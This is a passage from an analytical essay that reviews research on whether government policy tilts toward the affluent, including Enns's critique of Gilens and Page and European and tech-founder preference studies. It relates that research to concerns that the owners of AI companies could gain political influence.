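Enns argues that the adjustment is too large, because Gilens estimated shared error by comparing answers to differently worded questions and treated the whole difference as error. Some of that difference is sampling error, which typically accounted for about 18 percent of what Gilens called shared error in Enns's simulations for the middle and the affluent, though the figure ranged from under 1 percent to 65 percent. Some of it may also reflect real differences in opinion. One pair of questions asked about federal laws against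 violating people's privacy. Support was 13 to 16 points lower at every income level when the question mentioned putting companies out of business instead of making violations a crime. People may have preferred the milder penalty.

Enns then tried 3,744 combinations of smaller adjustments in the model with all three income groups. In 12 percent of them, the poor or the middle had a significantly positive slope. In another 44 percent, at least one of these groups had a significantly negative slope, which Gilens himself considers implausible. Enns counted adjustments close to zero as heavily as those close to Gilens's own, so these percentages are not probabilities. But they show that the result depends on the size of the adjustments, and nobody knows precisely what size is correct.

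Enns also replaced the adjustment for shared error with one for random error in each group's answers. This reversed Gilens and Page's result, giving a slope of 0.98 for the middle and −0.18 for the affluent. This version is also doubtful. Gilens put the reliability of his measure of overall public opinion at 0.82, where 1 would mean no error. If the measures for the middle and the affluent are about equally reliable and their errors are independent, the observed correlation between them can't exceed 0.82, but it is 0.94. Either the groups share some of the error, as Gilens says, or the measures are more reliable than he estimated.

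Gilens had already defended the joint model in *Simulating representation* (2016) against the worry that such closely correlated opinions make its estimates unstable. When he re-estimated the model's standard errors using 2,000 random samples drawn from the data, the errors hardly changed. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual proposals. But resampling the proposals can't show whether the adjustment for shared error is the right size.

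### Is a higher adoption rate an advantage?

Even after Enns's correction, policy seems to favour the affluent in one respect. For a given level of support among the poor, the odds of adoption are about three times as high if the affluent are keener than the poor (δ is 1.18, and e^1.18 is about 3.3). That would raise a proposal's chance of passing from 20 percent to 45 percent.

In a blog exchange with Enns, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the methodological point but thought the higher adoption rate sounded close to what people had generally taken from Gilens's work. He also doubted that readers ever took "politicians listen to rich people, not you" to mean that other people have no influence at all.

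Enns replied that much of the coverage had meant it literally. He also argued that a higher adoption rate is different from responsiveness. Legislators don't know how far apart rich and poor are on each proposal, and if they paid attention to both groups, they would presumably look for proposals that both liked. So something other than responsiveness must make proposals more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than the poor do.

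Enns also objected that the affluent may not benefit. In 1986, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor favoured cutting Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, by $700 million. Because the affluent supported the cut more than the poor did, the model predicts a higher chance of adoption than for other proposals with 17 percent support among the affluent, even though about 83 percent of them did not want it. Conversely, the model can predict a lower chance for a popular proposal. Ending a tax penalty on married couples and helping students pay for college each had 81 percent support among the affluent, but the model predicts a lower chance for student aid because even more of the poor wanted it.

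These cases show that a higher adoption rate can leave most affluent people worse off than a lower one would, even though the affluent still do better relative to the poor. Passing the Medicare cut, for example, would go against the wishes of about 83 percent of the affluent and 94 percent of the poor. Whenever the affluent are keener on a proposal than the poor are, adopting it satisfies a larger share of the affluent than of the poor, and rejecting it satisfies a smaller share. In the invented example, the share of the rich who get their way is on average 4 points higher than the share of the poor. This difference would disappear if the government adopted the same proportion of proposals whichever group was keener.

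Gelman is therefore right that the higher adoption rate matters. Other things being equal, it moves outcomes closer to what the affluent want than to what the poor want. This gives the affluent an advantage in congruence, but Enns is right that it doesn't establish that they have influence.

### Does the group intercept absorb influence?

Enns's correction has another problem. The group intercept depends on whether the affluent support a proposal more than the poor do, so it may absorb some of the influence of those preferences, which is what he wants to measure.

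A variation on the invented example shows that it can. Keep the same levels of support, but suppose that the government ignores the poor and sets the chance of adoption at 10 percent plus half of the rich's support. The adoption rates are now 30, 40 and 50 percent where the rich are keener, and 20, 30 and 40 percent where the poor are. An equation with the poor's support and a group intercept fits these figures perfectly:

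adoption = 0 + 0.5 × support among the poor + 20 points if the rich are keener

The slope of 0.5 should be attributed to the rich, and the extra 20 points come entirely from their influence. The equation gets this wrong because the share of the rich who support a proposal can be worked out from the share of the poor who do and which group is keener. In real data, the gap in support between the groups varies in size, so the group intercept reveals less about the opinions of the rich than it does here, but still a good deal.

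We can test whether the affluent's influence could explain the whole group intercept by holding their support constant. In this variation, the extra 20 points disappear if the equation includes the rich's support instead of the poor's. Once we know how many of the rich support a proposal, it makes no difference whether they support it more than the poor do. In Gilens's data, the difference remains. With the affluent's support held constant, Enns estimates a group intercept of 0.69, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.05. This roughly doubles the odds of adoption, so a proposal does better if the poor like it less, which would not happen if the government simply followed the affluent.

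When the affluent are compared with the middle instead of the poor, the remaining group intercept is 0.47, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.96. Because the interval includes zero, the government could still have followed the affluent and ignored the middle, though the estimate is some evidence against this.

What else could explain the part that remains? Taken literally, it could mean that the poor's support makes a proposal less likely to pass. The first invented table fits that interpretation as well:

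adoption = 22.5 + 0.625 × support among the rich − 0.375 × support among the poor

Legislators have no obvious reason to oppose proposals because the poor support them. The negative slope could instead come from survey error that affects both the poor and the affluent. If a slanted question raises measured support in both groups, high support among the poor is a sign that the affluent's support is inflated too. The regression then gives the poor a negative slope because their answers help correct for the error in measuring the affluent's opinions.

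The remaining difference could also have causes outside the surveys. Enns cites the political scientist Robert Erikson's suggestion that proposals favoured by people with lower incomes face a harder political environment. Organised interest groups, the very rich or politicians themselves may oppose these proposals. In a comment on the journal's page for Enns's article, the political theorist Terry Bouricius pointed out that most members of Congress are in the top tenth by income. They may share that group's preferences without responding to anyone. Geography could also contribute. Gelman recalls from his own research that differences between Republican and Democratic states followed the views of upper-income voters much more closely than those of lower-income voters. Politicians' positions could therefore match the views of richer constituents even if politicians paid those constituents no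 special attention.

These explanations have different implications for the argument about AI's owners. If proposals favoured by the poor fail because companies or very rich people block them, greater wealth from AI could make their opposition more effective. If the proposals fail because politicians come from affluent backgrounds, it is less clear that richer owners would change anything.

### The public as a whole

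Because he could not separate the income groups, Enns estimated how policy responds to the public as a whole and to the positions of interest groups. With each measure scaled from 0 to 1, the slopes were 3.11 for the general public, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups such as unions. Moving from the lowest to the highest public support multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22, compared with about 11 for moving from the strongest business opposition to the strongest business support.

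The difference between 3.11 and 2.37 could be due to chance. When Enns allowed for measurement error, the estimates were 2.73 for the public and 1.41 for business. The comparison also depends on how much opinion and business positions vary, because proposals rarely differ by the full length of either scale. Still, the comparison suggests that business lobbying only partly explains which proposals pass. Business positions are almost uncorrelated with public opinion (−0.07), so the regression can separate their effects much more easily than it can separate those of different income groups.

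A strong link between overall public support and policy can't show which members of the public the government follows. Overall support correlates closely with support among the poor (0.95), middle-income people (0.99) and the affluent (0.95), so a government that followed only the affluent would also appear to respond strongly to the public.

Enns is more hopeful. He told Gelman that there is strong evidence that policy responds to the general public, so more political engagement could give people more influence. Engagement may well help, but the slope for the public is not good evidence that it would, because Enns's own simulations show how easily one group can appear to have another's influence.

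Some coverage of Enns's article goes further than the article itself. The summary of a podcast interview with him on Strength In Numbers describes Gilens and Page's work as apparently "fatally flawed". It also says the middle and the affluent agreed about 94 percent of the time, which mistakes a correlation of 0.94 for a rate of agreement. Enns's narrower conclusion, that Gilens's data can't establish whether the middle has influence, is much better supported than the claim that American democracy treats income groups equally.

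Enns thanks Gilens for commenting on a draft of the article, but by June 2026 neither Gilens nor Page had posted a response on the journal's page. They could accept everything the article says about proposals with preference gaps and still defend the joint model, but they would need better evidence about how much error the income groups' answers share.

More surveys of the same kind would probably not settle the question, because rich and middle-income people would still agree on most proposals. Enns recommends surveying particular groups directly, running experiments on how officials treat different people, and linking campaign donations to what legislators do. An experiment can vary who approaches a legislator while keeping the request the same, which no analysis of Gilens's data can do.

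## Whether the tilt is larger where inequality is greater

The argument that AI owners' influence could become political disempowerment depends on policy tilting further toward the rich as inequality grows. The Monkey Cage's *The Inequality Road to Serfdom* (2010) quotes Bartels's warning that "increasing economic inequality may produce increasing inequality in political responsiveness", which could then lead to policies that widen the economic gap again. Researchers have looked for this effect of inequality on responsiveness by comparing countries and by following them over time. They have found no clear sign of it, but most of their tests could easily have missed it.

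### Is the United States unusual?

If inequality makes politics more unequal, the tilt should be especially large in the United States, which has higher inequality, weaker unions and more private money in politics than most rich democracies. Elkjær and Klitgaard (2021), in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, collected 1,163 estimates of responsiveness from 25 studies of the United States and other developed democracies. In about two-thirds of comparisons between rich and poor, political outcomes responded more strongly to the rich, while 12 percent favored the poor, 5 percent showed about equal responsiveness and the rest were ambiguous. In comparisons between the rich and the middle, outcomes responded more strongly to the rich about 60 percent of the time and to the middle about 10 percent.

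In 32 percent of the comparisons of rich and poor, outcomes moved with the wishes of the rich and against those of the poor. This was both the most common result and the most extreme. Its probability depended heavily on method, at 0.59 in joint models, which include several income groups at once, and 0.08 when researchers estimated a separate model for each group.

Some gap between the two methods is unsurprising. But Elkjær and Klitgaard reasoned that if joint models were detecting real differences in influence, the choice of method should matter less in Europe, where poorer people are supposed to have more political power. They found that it mattered just as much there, and took this as a hint that closely correlated opinions were distorting the joint models. That inference depends on the assumption that poorer Europeans do have more power, which is part of what the studies were trying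 to find out.

Nothing in the review suggests that the United States, the most unequal of the rich democracies, has the largest tilt. The extreme result appeared in about three in ten American comparisons and about seven in ten from elsewhere. Between the rich and the middle, the pattern was almost the same in the United States as elsewhere. These figures do not show that European politics is more unequal, because studies outside the United States rely more on joint models. The review also counts published results, and one article can contribute many of them.

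Comparisons between American states hold national institutions constant, and one of them supports Bartels. According to Elkjær and Klitgaard, Elizabeth Rigby and Gerald Wright found that Democratic state party platforms followed high-income opinion most closely, especially in states with high inequality. Republican platforms responded about equally to middle- and high-income opinion. Platforms are promises rather than laws, so this is indirect evidence about policy.

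### A test in thirty European countries

Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, directly tested the link between inequality and the tilt. They matched surveys on about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 European countries, from 1978 to 2017, with what governments had done five years later. For each proposal, they measured a group's congruence as the share of its members whose preference matched the outcome. When 60 percent of the poor favour a proposal, their congruence is 60 percent if the government adopts it and 40 percent if it does not.

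Average congruence was 53.7 percent for people with low incomes, 55.1 percent for those in the middle and 57.1 percent for those with high incomes. The gap of 3.4 percentage points between the affluent and the poor is small but persistent, with the affluent doing better on 64 percent of the proposals and in 92 percent of the years. The middle's position is less certain, because the middle did best when Persson and Sundell counted how often a majority of each group got its way, with 51 percent, against 48 percent for the affluent and 40 percent for the poor.

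Their averages also show where the gap in congruence comes from. On average, 51.3 percent of the poor and 48.0 percent of the affluent supported a proposed change. Let A be the part of this difference (affluent minus poor) that comes from proposals that passed, and N the part that comes from proposals that failed. Opposing a failed proposal counts as getting one's way, so N enters the congruence gap with the opposite sign:

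A + N = −3.3 (difference in support)

A − N = 3.4 (difference in congruence)

Adding the two equations gives an A of about 0.05 points, which means that the poor and the affluent supported the changes governments made about equally. Almost all of the gap comes from changes that the poor wanted more than the affluent did and that governments never made.

Some of this gap would exist even if governments ignored everyone's preferences. If they had adopted a quarter of the proposals at random, the affluent would have come out 1.6 points ahead because they were more content with existing policy. This matters for AI because new technology can shift income toward owners without any new law. People who wanted to tax or redistribute that income would need the government to act, while the owners could often keep it if the government did nothing. Inaction could therefore increasingly favour owners even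 if their influence stayed the same.

### How much the null result rules out

Persson and Sundell then tested whether the congruence gap between rich and poor was larger when inequality was higher. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The estimated slope was −6.4, which would mean a smaller gap at higher inequality, but with a standard error of 14.5 it was far from statistically significant.

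This result does not necessarily mean that inequality makes no difference. How large an effect it rules out depends on the scale of the Gini coefficients. The database used in the study publishes them from 0 to 100, but the study's slope makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, the margin of error for a ten-point rise in the Gini would be more than 280 percentage points, while the congruence gap cannot exceed 100.

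On the scale from 0 to 1, the 95 percent confidence interval for a rise of 0.1 is

0.1 × (−6.4 ± 1.96 × 14.5) = −3.5 to +2.2 percentage points

The average gap is 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with a rise of 0.1 either eliminating the affluent's advantage or increasing it by about two-thirds, to 5.6 points. A rise of 0.1 is large, somewhat less than the difference between Denmark and the United States. For a rise of 0.03, which is closer to what a typical European country has experienced in recent decades, the interval runs from −1.0 to +0.7. The study therefore gives some reason to think that ordinary changes in inequality have not transformed European politics, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of a large change.

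Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the standard errors treat the proposals as independent. The proposals come from at most 516 combinations of country and year, and all proposals from the same country and year have the same Gini coefficient. The regression also compares each country only with itself at other times, after removing changes common to all countries. This is sensible because countries such as Portugal and Denmark differ in many ways besides inequality, but it discards the differences between countries, which account for most of the variation in inequality.

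Persson and Sundell found no significant link with campaign finance rules, voter turnout or union membership either. The union result is more informative than the inequality result, because it suggests that a ten-point rise in membership would change the gap by less than a point in either direction. The campaign finance result is weak because it rests on experts' ratings of whether donations to national campaigns must be disclosed, which indicate little about how much donors can give.

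### Four countries with strong welfare states

Another group of researchers followed Gilens's method more closely. Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues, in *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe*, combined 1,958 proposals from Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and recorded whether each government adopted them within about two years. The online appendix to Lupu and Pontusson (2023), *Unequal Democracies*, the book that contains this study, gives the slopes when each income group is analysed separately:

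| Country | Poor | Middle | Affluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | −0.12 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Netherlands | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Norway | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Sweden | −0.05 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| All four | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.35 |

In the combined data, a 10-point rise in support among the affluent goes with a 3.5-point rise in a policy's chance of adoption, while the same rise among the poor goes with a 0.7-point rise. By this measure, Mathisen and colleagues found a larger tilt in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden than in Gilens's American data. Norway's tilt was similar to that of the United States.

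Germany and the Netherlands, which are somewhat more unequal than Norway and Sweden, have larger differences between affluent and poor. But four countries are too few to establish a pattern, and the United States, which is more unequal than any of them, does not fit it. The surveys also differ. Governments adopted 57 percent of the German proposals and 13 percent of the Swedish ones, perhaps because commercial pollsters in Germany asked about changes politicians were already discussing. When so few proposals pass, as in Sweden, no group's slope can be very large.

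To compare the affluent with the middle directly, Mathisen and colleagues estimated how much a proposal's chances rise when the affluent support it more than the middle does, holding the middle's support constant. If the affluent's support is 10 points higher, the chance of adoption rises by about 9 points in the combined data. They chose this measure to avoid the implausible negative slopes that joint models can produce. But for these two groups it is the joint model written another way:

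b × (affluent − middle) + c × middle = b × affluent + (c − b) × middle

The slope for the middle is still negative whenever b is larger than c, as it is here. Rearranging the equation does not remove survey errors, so the uncertainty in the joint models carries over to this estimate.

Mathisen and colleagues suggest that policy can tilt toward the affluent in countries that redistribute a lot because the big decisions came earlier, when unions and left-wing parties built the welfare states after the Second World War. Responsiveness measures how policy changes from its starting point. The proposals Gilens studied included privatising Social Security, the American public pension system, and raising the minimum wage from $4 to $5 an hour. European surveys asked fewer questions about cuts as radical as privatising pensions, and European policies were far more generous to begin with. Sweden and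 the United States could therefore have a similar tilt while poor people's lives differ greatly between them. Strong public programmes won by earlier voters may protect a country for a long time as inequality rises.

### Can better information look like influence?

*The Political Representation of Economic Interests* (Elkjær and Iversen, 2020) offers a different explanation for why the tilt looks so similar everywhere. It suggests that richer people may seem influential because they know more about economic policy.

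Their simulation has three classes. On average, the poor want the government to spend 50 percent of national income, the middle wants 30 percent and the rich want 10 percent. The government follows the middle exactly, so its spending averages 30 percent, but it spends more in recessions and less in booms, as standard economic advice recommends. The rich understand this advice, so they want the same adjustments. A quarter of the poor and 15 percent of the middle instead think of the government as a household that should cut back when money is short.

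Elkjær and Iversen built a model in which the middle class controlled policy. When they related changes in spending to changes in each class's preferences, only the rich had a significant slope, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the rich controlled policy. The slope appeared because the rich and the government were both reacting to the business cycle, not to each other.

The paper then examines real data from 21 democracies. When the preferences of different income groups were modeled together, only those of the affluent had a significant positive association with changes in social spending over two years, while only those of the middle class had one with the level of spending. Where middle-class support for reducing income differences was 10 points higher, social spending was higher by about 2 percent of GDP. There is also some evidence for the premise about knowledge, since the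 probability of being highly informed about politics rises from 19 percent in the poorest fifth of people to 35 percent in the richest.

The simulation shows that the usual method can make information look like influence. The real data are less convincing. The survey question behind the result on levels asks whether the government should reduce income differences, not how much it should spend. Both results also come from joint models with highly correlated opinions, a method that Elkjær and Klitgaard treat with suspicion in their own review.

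Mathisen and colleagues report that the tilt in the Swedish data grew when Persson extended the period for adopting a proposal to as much as ten years. This is some evidence against the explanation that the tilt comes from short-term adjustments that only the well informed follow, because such a tilt should fade over longer periods.

If information does explain most of the measured tilt, comparisons between countries are much less useful for the argument about AI. The tilt would not necessarily be larger in unequal countries, even if the rich had more real power there. The absence of a link between the tilt and inequality would then reflect who follows economic news rather than how much power the rich have.

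### Do the rich pay less as they get richer?

Researchers can also study unequal influence through taxes and benefits instead of opinion surveys. In *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, Elkjær and Iversen (2022) reasoned that if more money buys more influence, the rich should give up a smaller share of their income as they get richer relative to everyone else. They tested this in 17 democracies from 1980 to as late as 2019.

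The main measure is the transfer rate, which for the rich is taxes paid minus benefits received, divided by income after taxes and benefits. Someone who earns $1 million and pays $300,000 more in taxes than they receive in benefits has a rate of 300,000/700,000, or 43 percent. If that person's income doubles and the rate stays the same, the net payment doubles, and everyone else shares in the gain. A falling rate would suggest that the rich were gaining power over fiscal policy.

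On average, the top 1 percent's share of income before tax rose by more than a third between 1980 and 2016. Their transfer rate hardly changed when Elkjær and Iversen counted only cash benefits. When they also counted public services such as health care and schools, it rose from 57 to 68 percent. In Europe, the incomes of the middle fifth and the poorest fifth, after taxes and benefits, stayed within 5 percent of average income growth. These results are the best available support for doubting that inequality reinforces itself through politics.

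The estimated effect of inequality on the transfer rate is imprecise for the top 1 percent, although it is close to zero and much more precise for the top 10 and 20 percent. The figures that include services rest on the assumption that everyone receives an equal share of their value, so growth in public spending automatically looks like redistribution to people with lower incomes. But Elkjær and Iversen found similar trends when they assumed that only health spending redistributes.

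A more serious problem is that the rich can use influence to raise their income before tax. They might win weaker competition law, stronger patents or rules that make it harder for workers to organise. Their transfer rate could then stay constant while policy made them much richer. Owners of AI companies may care at least as much about copyright, liability and antitrust law as about income tax.

The United States is the clear exception. Average income there grew by 77 percent between 1980 and 2016, but income after taxes and benefits grew by only 56 percent for the middle fifth and 33 percent for the poorest fifth. If only health services count as redistributive, the poorest fifth gained 13 percent. The transfer rate of the American rich did not fall, but redistribution was too small to offset the rise in pre-tax inequality.

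Elkjær and Iversen suggest several plausible reasons why the American government failed to keep the gains widely shared, including the extra weight that American institutions give to rural areas, the many points at which a minority can block legislation, the power of business lobbies, and racial divisions that weaken support for helping the poor. But the United States is also the country in their data where the top 1 percent's share rose most, by 80 percent. It is the one case where inequality became extreme and the government failed to keep the gains widely shared, which is what Bartels's cycle would predict. One case is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and this gap in the evidence is troubling because many of the leading AI companies are American.

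### Has the tilt grown over time?

The four-country data go back to the 1960s in Norway and Sweden, so Mathisen and colleagues could compare the years before and after 1998. On economic and welfare issues, only right-leaning governments favoured the affluent over the middle before 1998. After 1998, left-leaning governments did so about as much as right-leaning ones, whose tilt also seemed to have grown.

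This is the closest thing to evidence that unequal influence increased as inequality rose. Survey errors that were the same in both periods could not have produced the change, though they could distort a single estimate of the tilt. The change is also hard to explain by affluent people paying more attention to politicians and adopting their views, since Mathisen and colleagues question why they would have done so under some governments and not others.

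But the change may have little to do with inequality. Social Democratic parties moved toward the political centre in the 1990s and put less emphasis on redistribution. Germany, which has the largest tilt of the four countries, also enters the data only in 1998, which would raise the later average even if nothing had changed elsewhere. Several of the differences between the periods are also within the margin of error.

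*Unevenly unequal responsiveness* (Rosset, Poltier and Pontusson, 2024) compares answers to survey questions asked in 2008 and again in 2019. It finds that support for progressive income tax and for more equal unemployment benefits grew in most Western European countries. Tax policy moved in the same direction as opinion, but unemployment policy did not.

Their earlier working paper, *Redistributive Policy Preferences and Government Responsiveness to Public Opinion* (2023), found that support for taxing the rich rose in every income group, while support for more equal unemployment benefits rose only among poor and middle-income people. Governments changed policy only on taxes, where the affluent had changed their minds too. That is what one would expect if the affluent had a veto, but the comparison covers only two policies. Rosset and colleagues prefer the explanation that economic considerations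 drive what governments try to do and public opinion limits what they can do. In that case, the opinion of the affluent may have made no difference.

### What these data cannot tell us about AI

All these studies rank people by income. Elkjær knew of no published research on how different kinds of asset ownership relate to representation when he wrote WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*, before his review with Klitgaard appeared in a journal. Surveys rarely ask about both assets and policy preferences. Persson and Sundell's high-income group is the top fifth of the population, most of whom live mainly on salaries or pensions. This group's advantage over the poor could stay the same even if a few hundred owners within it became far more powerful than the rest.

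The range of inequality is also narrow, with Gini coefficients for after-tax income in European countries mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. If AI made capital the source of nearly all income, and governments did not redistribute that income, it would be about as unequal as wealth, and the Gini coefficient could rise by 0.4 or more. Applying Persson and Sundell's slope to such a rise gives anything from a 14-point fall in the congruence gap to a 9-point increase. Even this wide range assumes that the gap changes linearly with inequality. Influence might instead grow slowly until a few people could finance a whole party or buy most of the news media, and quickly after that.

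Every country in these studies depends on its people's work. Elkjær and Iversen argue that this is partly why governments can still tax the rich. Advanced companies need highly skilled workers, who are concentrated in particular cities and hard to move, so the companies cannot easily leave when taxes rise. If AI could do those workers' jobs, governments would lose some of their power to tax capital. Fear of unemployment might still push policy toward redistribution, because in their theory the middle class supports transfers to the poor partly as insurance against becoming poor itself.

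## What the very rich want and how it differs

The affluent families in most responsiveness studies are far poorer than the very rich. In Enns's example, a couple who both teach in Bakersfield and earn $78,859 each just reach the 90th percentile, about $155,000 a year. A single teacher at the top of the city's pay scale, earning $118,012, would fall short. A $1 billion fortune with a 4 percent return would bring in $40 million a year, more than 250 times the couple's income.

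### Could the affluent still be a proxy?

Studies of the affluent could still reveal the influence of the very rich if the two groups wanted the same policies. To test this, Enns compared two correlations. Policy support among affluent and middle-income people correlates at 0.94 in Gilens's data, but the views of Chicago-area multimillionaires correlated with those of the general public at only 0.67 across 66 survey questions on policy.

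These two figures limit how closely the affluent and the very rich can agree. If the affluent think almost exactly like the middle, and the middle differs a good deal from the very rich, the affluent must differ from the very rich too. The highest possible correlation between the affluent and the very rich is

ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

where a is the correlation between the affluent and the middle, and b is the correlation between the middle and the very rich. With 0.94 and 0.67, the limit is 0.88. The affluent must therefore resemble the middle more than they resemble the very rich. Enns found the same thing by trying to simulate data in which they did not, which proved mathematically impossible.

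The proof depends on the figure of 0.94 being accurate. Gilens and Page believed that shared survey error had inflated it, so they lowered it to 0.78. Using 0.78 would raise the limit to 0.99 and leave the question unresolved. Enns also combines surveys that asked different questions in different years.

Some evidence supports using the views of people at the 90th income percentile as a proxy for those of the very rich. In the 2011 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a national survey, the views of the top 2 percent of earners on 13 policy questions correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent. But the top 2 percent make up a fifth of the top 10 percent, which raises the first correlation. A family at the 90th percentile is also the poorest in the top 10 percent, and may have less in common with the top 2 percent than the group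 as a whole does.

Even if the affluent are a poor proxy for the very rich, their estimated influence could include some that belongs to the very rich. Suppose 60 percent of middle-income people, 55 percent of the affluent and 30 percent of the very rich support a proposal. The affluent are much closer to the middle, but they differ from it in the same direction as the very rich. A regression that includes both the middle and the affluent relies on such small differences, so it could credit the affluent with the influence of the very rich. Gilens and Page's suspicion about the truly wealthy could therefore be correct.

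### Multimillionaires in Chicago

The Chicago figures come from *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013), a pilot study based on interviews with 83 wealthy people. Their median wealth was $7.5 million and the average was about $14 million.

The wealthy respondents were much more conservative than the public on economic questions. Seventeen percent thought the government should redistribute wealth through heavy taxes on the rich, compared with 52 percent of the public. Thirty-five percent wanted the federal government to spend whatever was necessary to give all children really good public schools, compared with 87 percent of the public. Forty percent favoured a minimum wage high enough to keep a full-time worker's family out of poverty, compared with 78 percent of the public. They also wanted less regulation of business.

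With 83 respondents, the margin of error on each figure is up to 11 percentage points, so chance can't explain gaps this large. The sample is much less informative about differences among the wealthy. People with $40 million or more seemed more conservative still, but the sample can't have included many of them.

The correlation of 0.67 also means that the wealthy and the public often ranked policies in a similar order. It is about the same as the correlation between middle-income and affluent people on proposals where Gilens found gaps of more than 10 points, and well above the 0.43 that Enns found between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Even if a government followed only multimillionaires, ordinary people could therefore get a fair amount of what they want by coincidence, though they would get much less on taxes and public services.

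A survey of Uruguayan workers, linked to their tax records, found that the top 1 percent of earners supported redistribution markedly less than the rest of the top half. Income and demographics did not fully explain the difference, which also reflected beliefs about merit and government. If opinion changes that sharply near the top, researchers cannot infer what billionaires want by extending a trend from the middle to the affluent.

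### Founders who would tax but not regulate

Many of the richest Americans now come from technology, and they may not think like the wealthy in general. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, surveyed founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. They contacted 4,245 people from an industry database and received 691 responses, mostly from millionaires. They also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public, and asked people in all three groups which of four statements came closest to their views:

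| The government should… | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9% | 62.6% | 2.8% | 31.8% |
| Redistribute but not regulate tightly | 60.1% | 34.7% | 20.9% | 30.3% |
| Regulate tightly but not redistribute | 2.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Do neither | 19.3% | 1.5% | 74.7% | 28.8% |

Adding the table's rows shows that 78 percent of founders wanted to tax the wealthy to fund social programmes, but only 21 percent wanted tight regulation of business. No other group in the table had a majority for that combination. The figures for millionaires in the public are rough because they come from only about 70 people.

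The founders gave similar answers to more specific questions. Some 83 percent supported higher taxes on people making over $1 million a year, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent also thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to have less influence, compared with 18 percent of Democratic donors. In an interview with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Malhotra summarised the founders' position as letting markets operate and redistributing income afterwards.

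Self-interest explains only part of founders' dislike of regulation. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent thought Uber's increase was fair and 96 percent thought the florists' was, though few of them probably had a financial stake in florists. Most Democrats and most Republicans in the public thought the florists' increase was unfair. Stanford computer science students, who did not yet have companies to protect, also tended to favour redistribution without tight regulation: 57 percent did, compared with 39 percent of biology students.

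Founders' support for redistribution is harder to judge, because the 2017 survey's tax questions were about people with high yearly incomes. Founders hold much of their wealth in shares, and they can avoid income tax on the gains by not selling. A tax on unrealised gains would reach that wealth directly, but the survey did not ask about one. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz described a Democratic proposal for such a tax as an eye-opening shock.

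People may also withdraw their support for a tax when they distrust the government that would collect it. In 2021, Colombian business organisations called for a progressive tax reform. A year later they opposed a largely similar one from the newly elected left-wing president, Gustavo Petro.

The survey also did not capture the richest owners as a group. Respondents had most often run companies with 11 to 100 employees. A founder of a company that size may share the values of someone who controls a leading AI company, but has far less to lose from antitrust law or a wealth tax.

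The politics of the industry's leaders also appear to have changed since 2017, when 75 percent of the founders said they had supported Hillary Clinton and 9 percent Donald Trump. Fortune (2025) described chief executives, investors and founders as increasingly conservative or libertarian, while many technology workers remained liberal. *Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reported that almost seven in ten people in Silicon Valley had voted against Trump. The owners of technology companies and their employees may therefore want quite different things.

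American Affairs disputes this account of a shift to the right, citing the 2017 survey as evidence that the industry's leaders were always uneasy allies of the Democrats. That is plausible, since a founder who disliked regulation in 2017 could switch parties without changing their policy views, because regulation had become more urgent. Only a repeat of the survey could show whether founders still support redistribution, and nobody appears to have published one, or a comparable survey of AI companies' owners.

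### What owners' preferences would change

Unequal influence changes policy only where people's preferences differ. Suppose the Democratic Party's position is a weighted average of what its voters and technology founders want, and the founders' weight rises from 20 to 50 percent. About 32 percent of Democratic voters want to make it easier to fire workers, compared with 82 percent of founders. The weighted average rises from 42 to 57 percent, so the party switches from opposing the change to supporting it. On taxing high incomes, where founders and Democratic voters broadly agree, the same increase in the founders' weight has almost no effect on the party's position.

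Broockman and colleagues argue that the effect of elite influence on inequality depends on the policy and on which industry's rich gain power. This complicates the cycle Bartels feared, because founders with the views in this survey would be more likely to increase inequality through labour law and market rules than through income tax.

If AI's owners shared these views and gained a lot of influence, the government might pay everyone a generous income while leaving companies free to decide how they use AI, whom they employ and how large they grow. Most people could then be materially secure but have little say over the economy, which is relative disempowerment. The income they received would also depend on the owners remaining willing to be taxed.

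Owners who shared the Chicago respondents' views would threaten living standards more immediately, because they would also resist the transfers. It therefore matters a good deal which survey better reflects the views of AI's owners, and neither survey sampled them.

### Do the very rich act together?

The very rich disagree in public about taxes. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 400 millionaires and billionaires from 24 countries signed an open letter asking political leaders to tax them more. The signatories are a small minority. Mother Jones' *Global Millionaires Say Yes to Taxing Extreme Wealth, Poll Finds* (2024) reported that the top 0.1 percent in the United States alone included roughly 184,300 households, with average wealth of $141.5 million, and predicted that they would fight any tax on their fortunes.

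Polling suggests that many less prominent millionaires agree with the letter. In Survation's *Survey of G20 Millionaires* (2026), 65 percent of 3,900 respondents favoured higher taxes on very wealthy people, and 82 percent wanted a limit on how much individuals could give to politicians and parties. A group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich sponsored the survey. According to its press release, Patriotic Millionaires' *Nearly 80 percent of millionaires think super rich buy political influence* (2026), respondents had to have more than $1 million in assets, excluding their homes, to qualify.

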